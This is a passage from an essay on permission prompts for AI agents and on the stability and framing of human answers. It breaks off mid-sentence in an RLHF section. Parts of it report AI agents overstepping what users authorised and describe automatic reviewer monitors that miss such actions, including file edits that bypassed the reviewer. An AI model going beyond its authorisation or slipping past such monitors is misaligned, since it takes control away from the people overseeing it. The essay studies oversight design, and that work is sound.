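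The size of the loss can matter even more. If an action has a 1% chance of causing five minutes of extra work, even a perfect reviewer prevents an expected loss of only 0.05 minutes. If it has the same chance of causing a loss of 50,000 minutes, a reviewer who catches only 5% of harmful actions prevents an expected loss of 25 minutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes Microsoft's position that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people, which this comparison supports. Some losses, such as a leaked medical record, are hard to measure in minutes, and the person who suffers them may not be the one who saves time by skipping the question.

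The rule leaves out the time lost to false refusals. Suppose, for illustration, that people refuse 3% of harmless requests and each mistake wastes ten minutes. The expected loss would be 0.99 × 0.03 × 10, or about 0.30 minutes per question. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the gain would fall from 0.41 minutes to 0.11. The rule also leaves out what an approval reveals about the action, which could affect what the agent does next.

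An unnecessary prompt may also make later questions less useful. If the catch rate drops steadily from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, each prompt lowers it by 0.24 percentage points. In the example, that makes every later question worth 0.012 minutes less. An unnecessary prompt at the start of the session would therefore lose about 0.6 minutes over the next 50 questions, more than twice the time lost to the interruption itself. This assumes that the prompts cause the decline, which Anthropic's data don't establish.

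*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is reliable up to a certain number of requests and then starts to miss harmful ones. In the simulation, sending the reviewer more actions beyond a certain point lets more harm through. Asking less often also makes it harder for an attacker to wear the reviewer out. Turan assumed the pattern of fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the simulation shows how too many questions could reduce safety but not how many are too many.

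### Deciding in advance with standing rules

A standing rule could replace a series of prompts with one decision. To test this, Yan asked 113 people to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

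The first group approved or refused every action. The second saw only the ten actions a model referred to them, including all seven that went too far. The third set four standing rules before the day began and answered prompts only where they had chosen "ask".

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. People who decided case by case blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions, those helped by the model blocked 53.9%, and those with standing rules blocked 39.6% (97 of 245). After adjusting for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared, Yan estimated that the blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower with standing rules than with case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points).

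Few of these failures came from people setting "allow" too generously. Participants had mostly chosen "ask", so most decisions reached them as prompts. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked. They approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the case-by-case group. This difference may partly arise because people who chose "never" for a class of actions saw no prompts about it, which left the more permissive participants to answer. But that can't explain why more excessive actions went ahead overall. People may have felt that setting the rules had already protected them, but Yan's experiment can't show whether this was the reason.

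Asking less often did not make people more careful here. The group with standing rules answered an average of 10.9 prompts, and the group helped by the model answered ten. Both approved a larger share of the excessive actions they saw than the group that answered all 18 prompts. A session of 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to have much effect. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

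The comparison has some weaknesses. The day was scripted, no real money or data was at risk, and Yan recruited extra participants for the standing-rule group after the original random assignment. The original sample gave a similar result, with standing rules blocking 25.0 points less than case-by-case approval.

To benefit from a standing rule, a user has to give up the chance to judge each case. Most participants were unwilling to do that, even where "never" would have blocked every excessive use of private information without stopping any necessary action. In that case, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", though they couldn't have known how well "never" would work when they set the rule. Yan suggests that software could learn narrower rules from repeated decisions and offer them to the user, such as allowing messages to one particular person.

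Anthropic found that many Claude Code users had given blanket permission for commands that run programs in languages such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything without asking. This saves users a lot of clicking, but they no longer control the actions most capable of causing damage.

### Checking at scheduled points

An agent can also do several steps and then stop for the user to check the result. Checking after every step takes a lot of time, but if the user checks only at the end, one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Zhou and colleagues developed a method for choosing when to stop.

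The method starts with the probability that the agent will get each step right. In one test, a shopping task had eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of success, so the chance of getting all eight right was 0.875⁸, or about 34%. For each possible stopping point, the method adds up the time needed to check the result and, if there is a mistake, to find it and redo the work. It weights each possible mistake by how likely it is to be the first, then works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule of stops with the lowest expected time.

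Forty-eight people tried this schedule and a single check at the end, using a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Scheduled checks reduced the average completion time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred them. Nearly all of the benefit came from catching early mistakes, which cut completion time by about 29%. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task about 4.5% slower.

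Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with one final check, not with permission before every action, so their result doesn't show that scheduled checks are safer than permission prompts. The method also counts only time and assumes that a person who checks the work will notice a mistake. In an earlier study with eight people, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials. Anthropic's testers missed far more, though they had to judge a command before it ran and weren't looking for a mistake.

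Users get fewer interruptions but give up their say over the steps between checks. That is reasonable when an agent is choosing office supplies and can put the wrong item back, but a check is too late if the agent has already sent a private document. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent seems, so users would again have to answer a permission prompt for those actions.

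### Predicting what the user would allow

Software could also learn from a user's earlier answers and stop asking when it can predict the next one. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* tests this for requests to share personal data. The system predicts whether a user would always or never share a particular piece of data by giving a language model information about the user, their earlier decisions, and predictions based on people who made similar choices.

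The system predicted 85.1% of these decisions correctly, but always predicting yes would have been right 69.3% of the time, because people had agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions. With no record of a user's earlier decisions, the system was right only 66.9% of the time. Accuracy rose by 10.8 points when the system had decisions from just one to four earlier tasks.

More importantly, the system would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the user had said never to share it. When it made only the predictions it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered only 25.9% of requests and left the user to answer the rest.

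Even a system that perfectly predicts what someone will approve may not protect them. When participants thought unnecessary data was needed for a task, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. A system trained on those answers would learn to share the same unnecessary data without asking. Users also lose the chance to notice when their circumstances have changed, for example when they no longer trust a company they once allowed to see their travel plans. They would need a record of what the system had decided for them and a way to overrule its future decisions.

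### Letting another model decide

Automatic review replaces the person's judgement of an action instead of predicting it. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer is a model that sees the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of files Claude has read. This makes the reviewer less likely to approve an action because of Claude's arguments or hostile text in a file. A fast first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one decides whether to block them.

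The complete system wrongly refused 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not want Claude to overwrite the project's saved history. Automatic review avoids the problem of human fatigue, but it still depends on interpreting the user's earlier instructions correctly.

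In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, outside researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because some file edits bypassed the reviewer.

In August, Anthropic also compared sessions from ordinary use that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But people had chosen their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work. Another model graded the harm. These figures support the tester study but don't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

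The time saved is easier to establish. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Giri and Raina report a similar result from a trial of automatic review in Kiro by Amazon employees. About 30% of actions went to the reviewing model, which passed about 2% of those to the user, or roughly six in every 1,000 actions overall. The median review took less than a second.

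Once a good automatic reviewer is in place, having a person check everything it allows may not be worthwhile. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed in the tester study, people caught six, or about 5%. In the earlier example, automatic review with an 89% catch rate would reduce the chance of harm from 1% to about 0.11%. Asking a person as well would then take 0.27 minutes and prevent an expected loss of only 0.03 minutes. People might do better if they saw only a few carefully chosen requests, but the study didn't test this.

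Automatic review takes more control from the user than the other methods. The user may never see an action that the model allows, and may not know which instruction the model treated as permission. Claude Code also suspends a user's broadest "allow" rules while auto mode is on, because those rules would let dangerous commands skip the review. Kiro leaves more of the choice with the user. Its automatic review is off by default and covers only actions the user has set no rule for, so a user can require Kiro to ask about deletions while leaving routine edits to the model.

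Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that a business depends on. The potential losses are so large that a question can be worth asking even if the reviewer seldom catches a problem. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a company that follows this advice also needs to give its reviewers enough time and information to do better.

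## Different answers to the same question

Someone who understands an action and pays full attention to it may still approve it on Monday and refuse it on Thursday. Response stability is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again, and an agent that asks only once can't measure it. Some people's answers vary because they have no opinion, and others' vary because they form one as they answer. People may also find the options almost equally good, or change their minds.

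### Answering without an opinion

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which researchers asked the same American adults the same policy questions over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

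Suppose that everyone either had a fixed view or answered at random, and that s is the share with a fixed view. The share who take the same side twice is then

s + (1 − s) / 2

For this to equal 13/20, s has to be 0.3, which means about 70% of people would have been answering at random. That is only a rough illustration, because some people must have really changed their minds.

Converse used a third interview to see how common real changes were. If people's views had shifted gradually, their answers in the second interview should have predicted those in the third better than their first answers did. In general, the two predicted them equally well. For one question, about whether government or private business should provide services such as housing and electricity, the data almost perfectly fitted a model in which some people held fixed views and the rest answered at random. The model fitted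 other questions less well, and Converse allowed for a small group whose opinions had changed.

People who had shown a particular interest in the subject elsewhere in their interviews gave much more stable answers to the same questions. Badly written questions could also produce unstable answers, but the wording seemed to work for those who cared about the issue, while many of the rest were giving non-attitudes.

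A more direct way to find non-attitudes is to ask about something that doesn't exist. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) describes earlier American surveys in which about a third of people gave an opinion on an imaginary "Public Affairs Act". The share fell to around one in ten when interviewers let people say they had no opinion before asking for one. *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) reports further experiments with three invented issues. It concludes that people answer largely because of pressure from the way interviewers ask the questions and handle "don't know" responses.

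These answers may be less random than coin tosses. Sturgis and Smith asked people in Britain about a fictitious "Monetary Control Bill" and concluded that people work out what the question probably means, then base their answer partly on party loyalty. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, while those who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to. Willingness to answer is therefore a poor sign that someone knows the subject.

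An agent can also pressure people to answer questions they have no opinion on. Suppose a coding agent asks whether a website should store copies of its pages for five minutes or an hour, with a button for each. A user who has never thought about this may guess that longer is better and click "one hour". If the agent saves that as a preference, it will treat a guess as an instruction in later projects. A "no preference" button would have been just as easy to click, though some people would probably still guess.

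### Preferences formed while answering

People can also care about a choice without having an answer ready. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, based on whatever stands out at that moment. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a sign of this called preference reversal, in which people may pick one option when choosing between two but give the other a higher number when asked how much each is worth.

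Here is an illustrative pair of bets:

- **Bet A:** a 90% chance of winning $10.
- **Bet B:** a 15% chance of winning $60.

Both bets are worth $9 on average. A person asked to choose between them might take bet A because they will probably win something. The same person might say that A is worth $8 to them and B is worth $12, because a question about dollars draws attention to B's $60 prize.

These answers can't all come from one fixed ranking. Someone who acted on them could pay $12 for bet B, swap it for bet A, which they prefer, and then sell bet A for $8. They would end up with no bet and $4 less than they started with.

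Asking the same question again might not reveal the problem, because the person could choose bet A every time and still put a higher price on bet B every time. A shopping agent could face the same problem if it asked a user to pick one of two coats and then asked for the most they would pay for each. The user might pick the practical coat but be willing to pay more for the glamorous one. Since the user would have understood both questions, the agent would have no obvious reason to trust one answer over the other.

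Ghafouri and colleagues describe a related idea from research on political opinion, in which people hold a range of considerations on a topic instead of a single position. On this account, a person's answer depends on which considerations come to mind, so it can vary even though each consideration matters to them.

### Choosing between kidney patients

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people change their answers to moral questions. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 of these choices, and people could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs of patients appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and of the facts about them to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

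One study recruited 30 people, and a second, more complicated one recruited 82. Many dropped out or missed sessions, so the results come from the people who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

In each study, three of the repeated pairs were meant to be easy and the others controversial. For example, in one of the pairs meant to be controversial, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years for a kidney. The second would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependants and had waited three years. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work. Participants chose the first patient 52.9% of the time.

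People gave their usual answer on the easy pairs at least 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. For the four pairs that did divide participants, the rate for each pair was between 10% and 14%.

These rates measure how often people departed from their own more common answer. Someone who tossed a coin each time would do so about 41% of the time over 20 showings, so most participants were not answering at random. But an agent that asked the same question twice would see inconsistency more often than these rates suggest. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give two different answers about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). On the controversial pairs in the larger study, some people always gave the same answer, while others gave each answer half the time. Only five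 of the 52 participants answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

In the larger study, a window appeared after each choice, telling the participant which patient they were about to give the kidney to. They had to click "Yes, continue" or "No, go back". People went back in under 2% of trials for every repeated pair, including the controversial ones. Misclicks therefore probably explain few of the changed answers.

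The confirmation window also shows the limits of asking "Are you sure?" It appeared seconds after the choice and added no new information, so the considerations behind the answer were still fresh. Someone could choose and confirm one patient on Monday and the other on Thursday. A similar window in an agent could catch a wrong click, but it would be a poor test of whether the user will still agree next week.

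Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes either. On the controversial pairs in the larger study, unusual answers took an average of 11.4 to 13.7 seconds, and usual answers 9.1 to 10.0 seconds. The difficulty of the choice was a better explanation. The researchers used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each fact, then used those weights to score each patient. When a participant's scores for the two patients were close, their answers tended to be less stable. The correlation between the gap in scores and stability was 0.43 for the controversial pairs. Having more facts to compare was not enough to make people inconsistent, since one of the easy pairs differed in all five facts and still had 99% stability.

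These results suggest that an agent should be more cautious about a user's answer when the options are close, and perhaps when the user is slow to respond. But the link with response time is weak, and a user at home may be slow for an unrelated reason, such as a phone call.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found similar rates. On average, the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check changed their answers to the same pair about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. More than 1,400 people had taken part at some stage. Those who stayed may have been more conscientious than those who left, in which case the true rates would be higher.

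Participants in both projects were members of the public making hypothetical decisions. Doctors or patients might answer more consistently because they have thought about such choices before, but they might also feel more torn when the outcome is real.

### Giving reasons for a choice never made

An experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that when an agent doubts an answer, asking the user to explain it is a weak check. The experiment tested for choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice for a different one.

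Fifty people recruited online each chose the better of two AI responses 20 times, with a new pair each time. On some trials, they then had to explain their choice while seeing only the response they had chosen. On four trials per person, the screen instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it.

Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. When the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star", one participant chose a response that mentioned the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant saw the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it for being specific and accurate.

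Not all of the undetected swaps led to invented reasons like these. Wu sorted the explanations by which response they seemed to describe:

| Explanation | Swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 (9.0%) |
| Described the response the person had originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Described the response the person had rejected | 42 (21.0%) |
| Too vague to match with either response | 71 (35.5%) |

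Only 42 explanations clearly defended a choice the person had never made. The 69 that described the original choice suggest that many people remembered something about their preference, even though they didn't object to the swap.

Some participants may also have noticed and kept quiet. A swap counted as detected only if the person said in their explanation that the response was not the one they had chosen. Nine people never did this, but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that the difference doesn't matter for training data, because a person who silently notices an error leaves the same record as one who doesn't notice. It does matter for judging what people know, because someone who goes along with a mistake may still have a clear preference.

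The experiment was small, and its participants had little reason to care about the responses. They agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%, so many of the choices may have been close. Annotation tools often keep both responses on the screen, which would make a swap easier to spot. Language models first classified the explanations, although Wu reports that all of the classifications were then checked by hand.

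The 91% figure does not measure response stability, because participants never judged the same pair twice. A person could have a firm preference and still miss a swap. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, people detected between a third and a half of the changes, which suggests that they notice more when they already have views on the subject.

Even so, the experiment gives agents a reason to be careful when summarising earlier answers. Suppose a user told an agent to archive old invoices, and a week later the agent says, "You asked me to delete the old invoices. Shall I continue?" The user may trust the summary and say yes. It would be safer for the agent to quote the user's original words than to rely on the user to notice the mistake.

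### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' answers into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artefacts and genuine preferences. A measurement artefact is an answer produced by a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or an annotator who didn't read the text. They argue that developers should identify which kind of answer they have before deciding how to combine different people's answers.

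To illustrate the division, they looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which a person gave the same exchange ratings at least 15 points apart on different occasions, and classified each one.

| Kind of answer | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A simple reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 from the same person | Exclude it or give it less weight |
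| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message received 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement received 63 and 85 | Use it as evidence of what the person values |

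The cases are useful examples, but the counts don't show how common each kind of answer is. The researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings, so they left out every genuine preference that stayed the same. They also relied on their own judgement about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to care about them, but someone tired of cheerful chatbots might prefer responses without them.

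Ghafouri and colleagues also examined ratings from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of 150 prompts that 100 people each rated for harmfulness. They found three pairs of prompts that seemed to make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's control systems while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request about suppressing automatic shutdowns.

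The researchers treat this as a sign of constructed preferences. That seems likely for a difference of 100 points, but smaller ones may reflect real differences in meaning. People gave the request that mentioned alarms an average of 79.6 and the other 64.7. They may have thought that ignoring an alarm showed a clearer intention to cause harm.

### How much inconsistent annotators change the result

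Inconsistency matters more if it changes a group's label. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent annotators from the PluriHarms data flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five of the remaining annotators, counted ratings above 50 as votes for "harmful", and compared the verdicts with those from draws on the full pool.

Their detailed results suggest a smaller effect. The verdict flipped for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. With 150 prompts, 17 flips would be 11.3% and the combined 28 would be 18.7%, so the headline figure appears to add the two comparisons together. If so, removing the less consistent half changes about one verdict in nine, which is still a substantial effect for labels that may be used to train a model.

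It is also doubtful that the people they removed were inconsistent. Instead of repeating questions, the researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random groups of prompts. But PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. Someone who gives 5 to a mild question about privacy and 95 to a plan for stealing medical records would look less consistent than someone who gives 80 to everything about privacy, even though the first person's ratings vary because they noticed the difference between the prompts.

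This could help explain why the less consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive, and that inconsistency therefore biases the result. But careful annotators might also give lower ratings on average if they recognised that some prompts on an alarming theme were harmless. Asking the same people the same questions again would show which explanation is better.

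### When a changed answer is real

A changed answer can also contain useful information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for A. Discarding the answers because they vary would lose that information, and recording only "A" would overstate the preference.

A developer who knows only the total for a group can't tell whether its members have weak preferences. Option A will win 75% of the time if every annotator mildly prefers it and chooses it 75% of the time, but also if half of the annotators always choose it and the other half toss a coin. The developer would need several answers from each person to tell these two groups apart.

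Someone may also change their answer because they don't mind which option is chosen. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a participant who gives two patients equal priority for a kidney could pick either one and still be following a consistent rule. If a user is equally happy with two fonts, the agent can choose one. It should be more careful when the decision affects others, because the patients would care very much who received the kidney. A manager may not mind which of two employees' folders an agent deletes, but the employees probably will.

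When someone gives a different answer because they have thought again and changed their mind, an agent should usually follow the new answer. Keswani and colleagues looked for such changes by modelling how each person weighed the facts about the patients in each session. For the 147 people who were most consistent in both their answers and their reasoning, the models depended on fewer facts over time. These people may have been working out what mattered most to them. They may also have grown tired and started to ignore some of the details, in which case their earlier answers would be the better guide.

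Another 153 people were unstable in both respects, and the weight they gave to each fact shifted considerably between sessions. Some may have treated each case as new, and others may have answered more or less at random. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a person's choices alone, even over several sessions, can't reliably show why that person changed.

Repeating a question can help distinguish a change of mind from a random answer, because a considered change should last. Someone who answers "allow", then "refuse", then "refuse" again seems to have changed their mind. But someone who answers "allow" and then chooses at random twice, with equal odds, will give the same sequence a quarter of the time, and few users would tolerate enough repeated questions to tell the two apart.

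Keswani and colleagues suggest collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. But some people in Wu's experiment readily explained choices they hadn't made, so an agent shouldn't accept just any reason. A reason is more useful if the agent can check it. For example, if a user agreed to delete a folder but now refuses because they've learned it has no backup, the agent can check whether a backup exists.

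## How wording, order and defaults change the answer

A person who answers consistently when an agent repeats a question may still answer differently when the agent rewords it. The wording can emphasize a loss, include an assumption or make one answer easier to give. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and laboratory experiments that did not involve AI agents, so the agent prompts below are illustrations, not measured results. Hossain and colleagues probably ran the closest test with an agent. They compared two layouts of the same facts, and the result was compatible with no effect.

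### Gains and losses

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72%. Another 155 students read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option.

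Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which makes the certain option attractive. But 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which makes the gamble attractive.

The effect has been replicated, though it now looks smaller. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment and several others with 6,344 people in 36 samples. They measured effects with Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For the disease problem, d was 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original. If about half of people choose each option overall, 0.60 corresponds to a gap of about 29 percentage points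 between the two groups, compared with 50 in the original.

Framing also affects moral judgements. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, found an average d of 0.50 when different people saw each wording. It also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and correcting for this reduced the estimate.

Frames may change people's answers partly by changing what they think of first. *A meta analysis of query theory*, which combines the results of 27 papers, found that frames affect the order in which reasons come to mind (d = 0.34), and that these reasons partly explain people's choices.

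Suppose an agent is repairing a damaged disk with 600 files on it. It can describe the same cautious method as one that "will recover 200 files" or one that "will lose 400 files". A user who sees the second description may be more willing to try a risky repair that could lose everything.

### Yes-or-no questions

Agreement bias is a tendency to say yes whatever the question. One way to look for it is to reverse a question and see whether people reverse their answers.

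In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) asked people at the end of an online survey whether they wanted to hear about future ones. Some saw the line "Notify me about more health surveys" and others saw "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", both with the answers "Yes" and "No". With the positive line, 91.7% consented by clicking "Yes". With the negative line, 71.1% clicked "Yes", so only 28.9% consented. If the two groups were alike, at least 62.8% of people would have clicked "Yes" whichever line they saw (91.7 + 71.1 − 100).

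A strong tendency to agree could explain this result, but not the answers to a similar question about receiving information on organ donation. Only 24.9% said yes to "Send me more information", and only 35.4% said yes to the version with "Do NOT", so at least 39.7% would have said no to both.

People may have overlooked the "NOT", which would also explain both results. Above each line, the page had already asked in ordinary positive wording whether they were interested, and many may have answered that question instead. The participants took surveys for pay, so they may well have wanted more surveys but not more reading about organ donation. This is a guess, but agents could cause the same confusion. If an agent asks "Would you like a backup first?" and then shows "Skip the backup: Yes / No", a user who wants a backup may click "Yes" and not get one.

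The choice of verb matters too. In 1941, Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans said no when asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. A bias toward agreeing would have had the opposite effect, so people seem to have been reluctant to forbid something. Klein and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with a d of 1.96. That could mean a gap of up to 70 percentage points, far more than Rugg's 16, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

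An agent seeking a standing rule could ask "Should I be allowed to email customers?" or "Should I be forbidden from emailing customers?" The second wording would probably leave the agent with more freedom.

### Questions that take something for granted

A leading question suggests the desired answer or treats an unsettled point as settled. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, changing only the verb that described the collision. According to Save My Exams, a revision website, the average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour when the verb was "smashed", which presupposes a violent collision, and 31.8 when it was "contacted".

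Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer (1974)* notes that critics question how well laboratory films represent witnessing a real accident. But an agent's user may be in a similar position to the participants, because users often have to judge something they saw only briefly or didn't see at all. The wording of the question also seemed to affect what participants remembered a week later, which is a separate problem from its effect on their immediate answers.

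An agent might ask, "Which of these unused accounts should I close first?" The user can choose one without considering whether the accounts are unused or whether any should be closed. The agent might then treat that choice as permission to close all of them, which it never directly asked for.

### The order of questions and options

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one. In a study published in 1950, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether communist reporters should be able to work in the United States. People were more likely to say yes if they had first answered a question about letting American reporters into communist countries, perhaps because they felt obliged to be fair. Klein and colleagues repeated the study with updated countries and found a somewhat larger effect (d = 0.30, compared with 0.16 in the original).

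An office agent could produce the same effect by asking "May I look at your colleague's calendar?" and then "May your colleague's agent look at yours?" Someone who has just said yes to the first may find it awkward to refuse the second.

The order of options within a single question can also matter, because a busy person may choose the first acceptable option without comparing the rest. If an agent always lists its own plan first, people may choose that plan more often.

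Splitting up a decision can also lead people to a worse result. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices and told them to look at both before answering:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

73% of people chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite combination, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and is better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the combined amounts, all of them chose the better combination.

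Permission prompts split decisions in the same way. A user who approves a cheap flight and then a hotel near the airport might have refused the trip if the agent had shown its total cost.

### Preselected answers

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. In a 2003 experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their status as organ donors. When people were donors by default, 82% remained donors, compared with 42% who chose to become donors when they were not.

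Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this as part of a study of 1,920 people and found a much smaller gap, 73.5% compared with 62.5%. When nothing was preselected, 69.7% chose to donate. Defaults made no overall difference to whether people signed up for future surveys, but 50.2% agreed to receive information about organ donation when that was the default, compared with 37.3% when the default was not to receive it.

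When results vary this much, their average is little help in predicting the effect of one preselected button. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) makes this criticism of a meta-analysis that combined 447 effects of "nudges", which include defaults, into a single effect size (d = 0.43). The studies used different methods, people and outcomes, so their effects are unlikely to be the same size.

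Defaults may matter more outside experiments. Chandrashekar and colleagues describe two American states that offered drivers the same choice between cheaper car insurance and a fuller right to sue after an accident. In Pennsylvania, where the fuller right was the default, 75% of drivers paid for it, compared with 20% in New Jersey, where drivers had to add it. Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large and the choice involved real money.

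A preselected box in a permission prompt could matter more than the main question. If "Remember this choice" is already ticked, a user who means to approve one email may also approve all future ones.

### Options left out

People also infer what is normal from the answer options. In 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. One group's options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half ...". Fewer people in the first group reported watching more than two and a half hours. Klein and colleagues found almost the same effect (d = 0.49, compared with 0.50 in the original study).

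A shopping agent might ask for a spending limit and offer $10, $20 or $50, which makes $50 look generous. If it offered $50, $100 or $200 instead, $50 would look cautious.

Leaving out an option can do more damage. If an agent asks whether to delete old records now or tonight, a user who would rather archive them, or who doesn't know, has no way to say so. In the surveys about imaginary laws, far fewer people invented an opinion when they could easily say they had none.

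### Changing answers to suit an algorithm

Developers can also use these effects deliberately. RLHF relies on an assumption about how people turn their goals into choices, and if that assumption is wrong, the system can learn the wrong goals. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answered so that their choices would better fit the assumption.

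Their participants learned a simple game in which a van drives around a grid, then compared pairs of short paths. The researchers concentrated on two preference models, which are assumptions about how people choose. Under the partial return model, people prefer the path that has earned more points so far. Under the regret model, they prefer the path that departs least from the best possible play. When moves have predictable results,

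regret = V(start) − (points so far + V(end))

where V is the most points a player could still earn from that position.

In a made-up example, the van loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal five moves away. It can collect each coin only once. Over three moves, the van collects two coins but drives away from the goal on path A, and drives straight towards the goal on path B.

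| Path | Points so far | Best possible points still to come | Best possible total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 42 | 41 | 4 |
| B | −3 | 48 | 45 | 0 |

With these scores, the RLHF formula for comparisons predicts that about 88% of people will choose A under the partial return model, and that about 98% will choose B under the regret model. The paper also gives the example of a lottery, where partial return measures the outcome, so winning is better than losing, while regret measures the decision to buy a ticket, which is poor even if the ticket wins.

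They tried three ways of influencing people:

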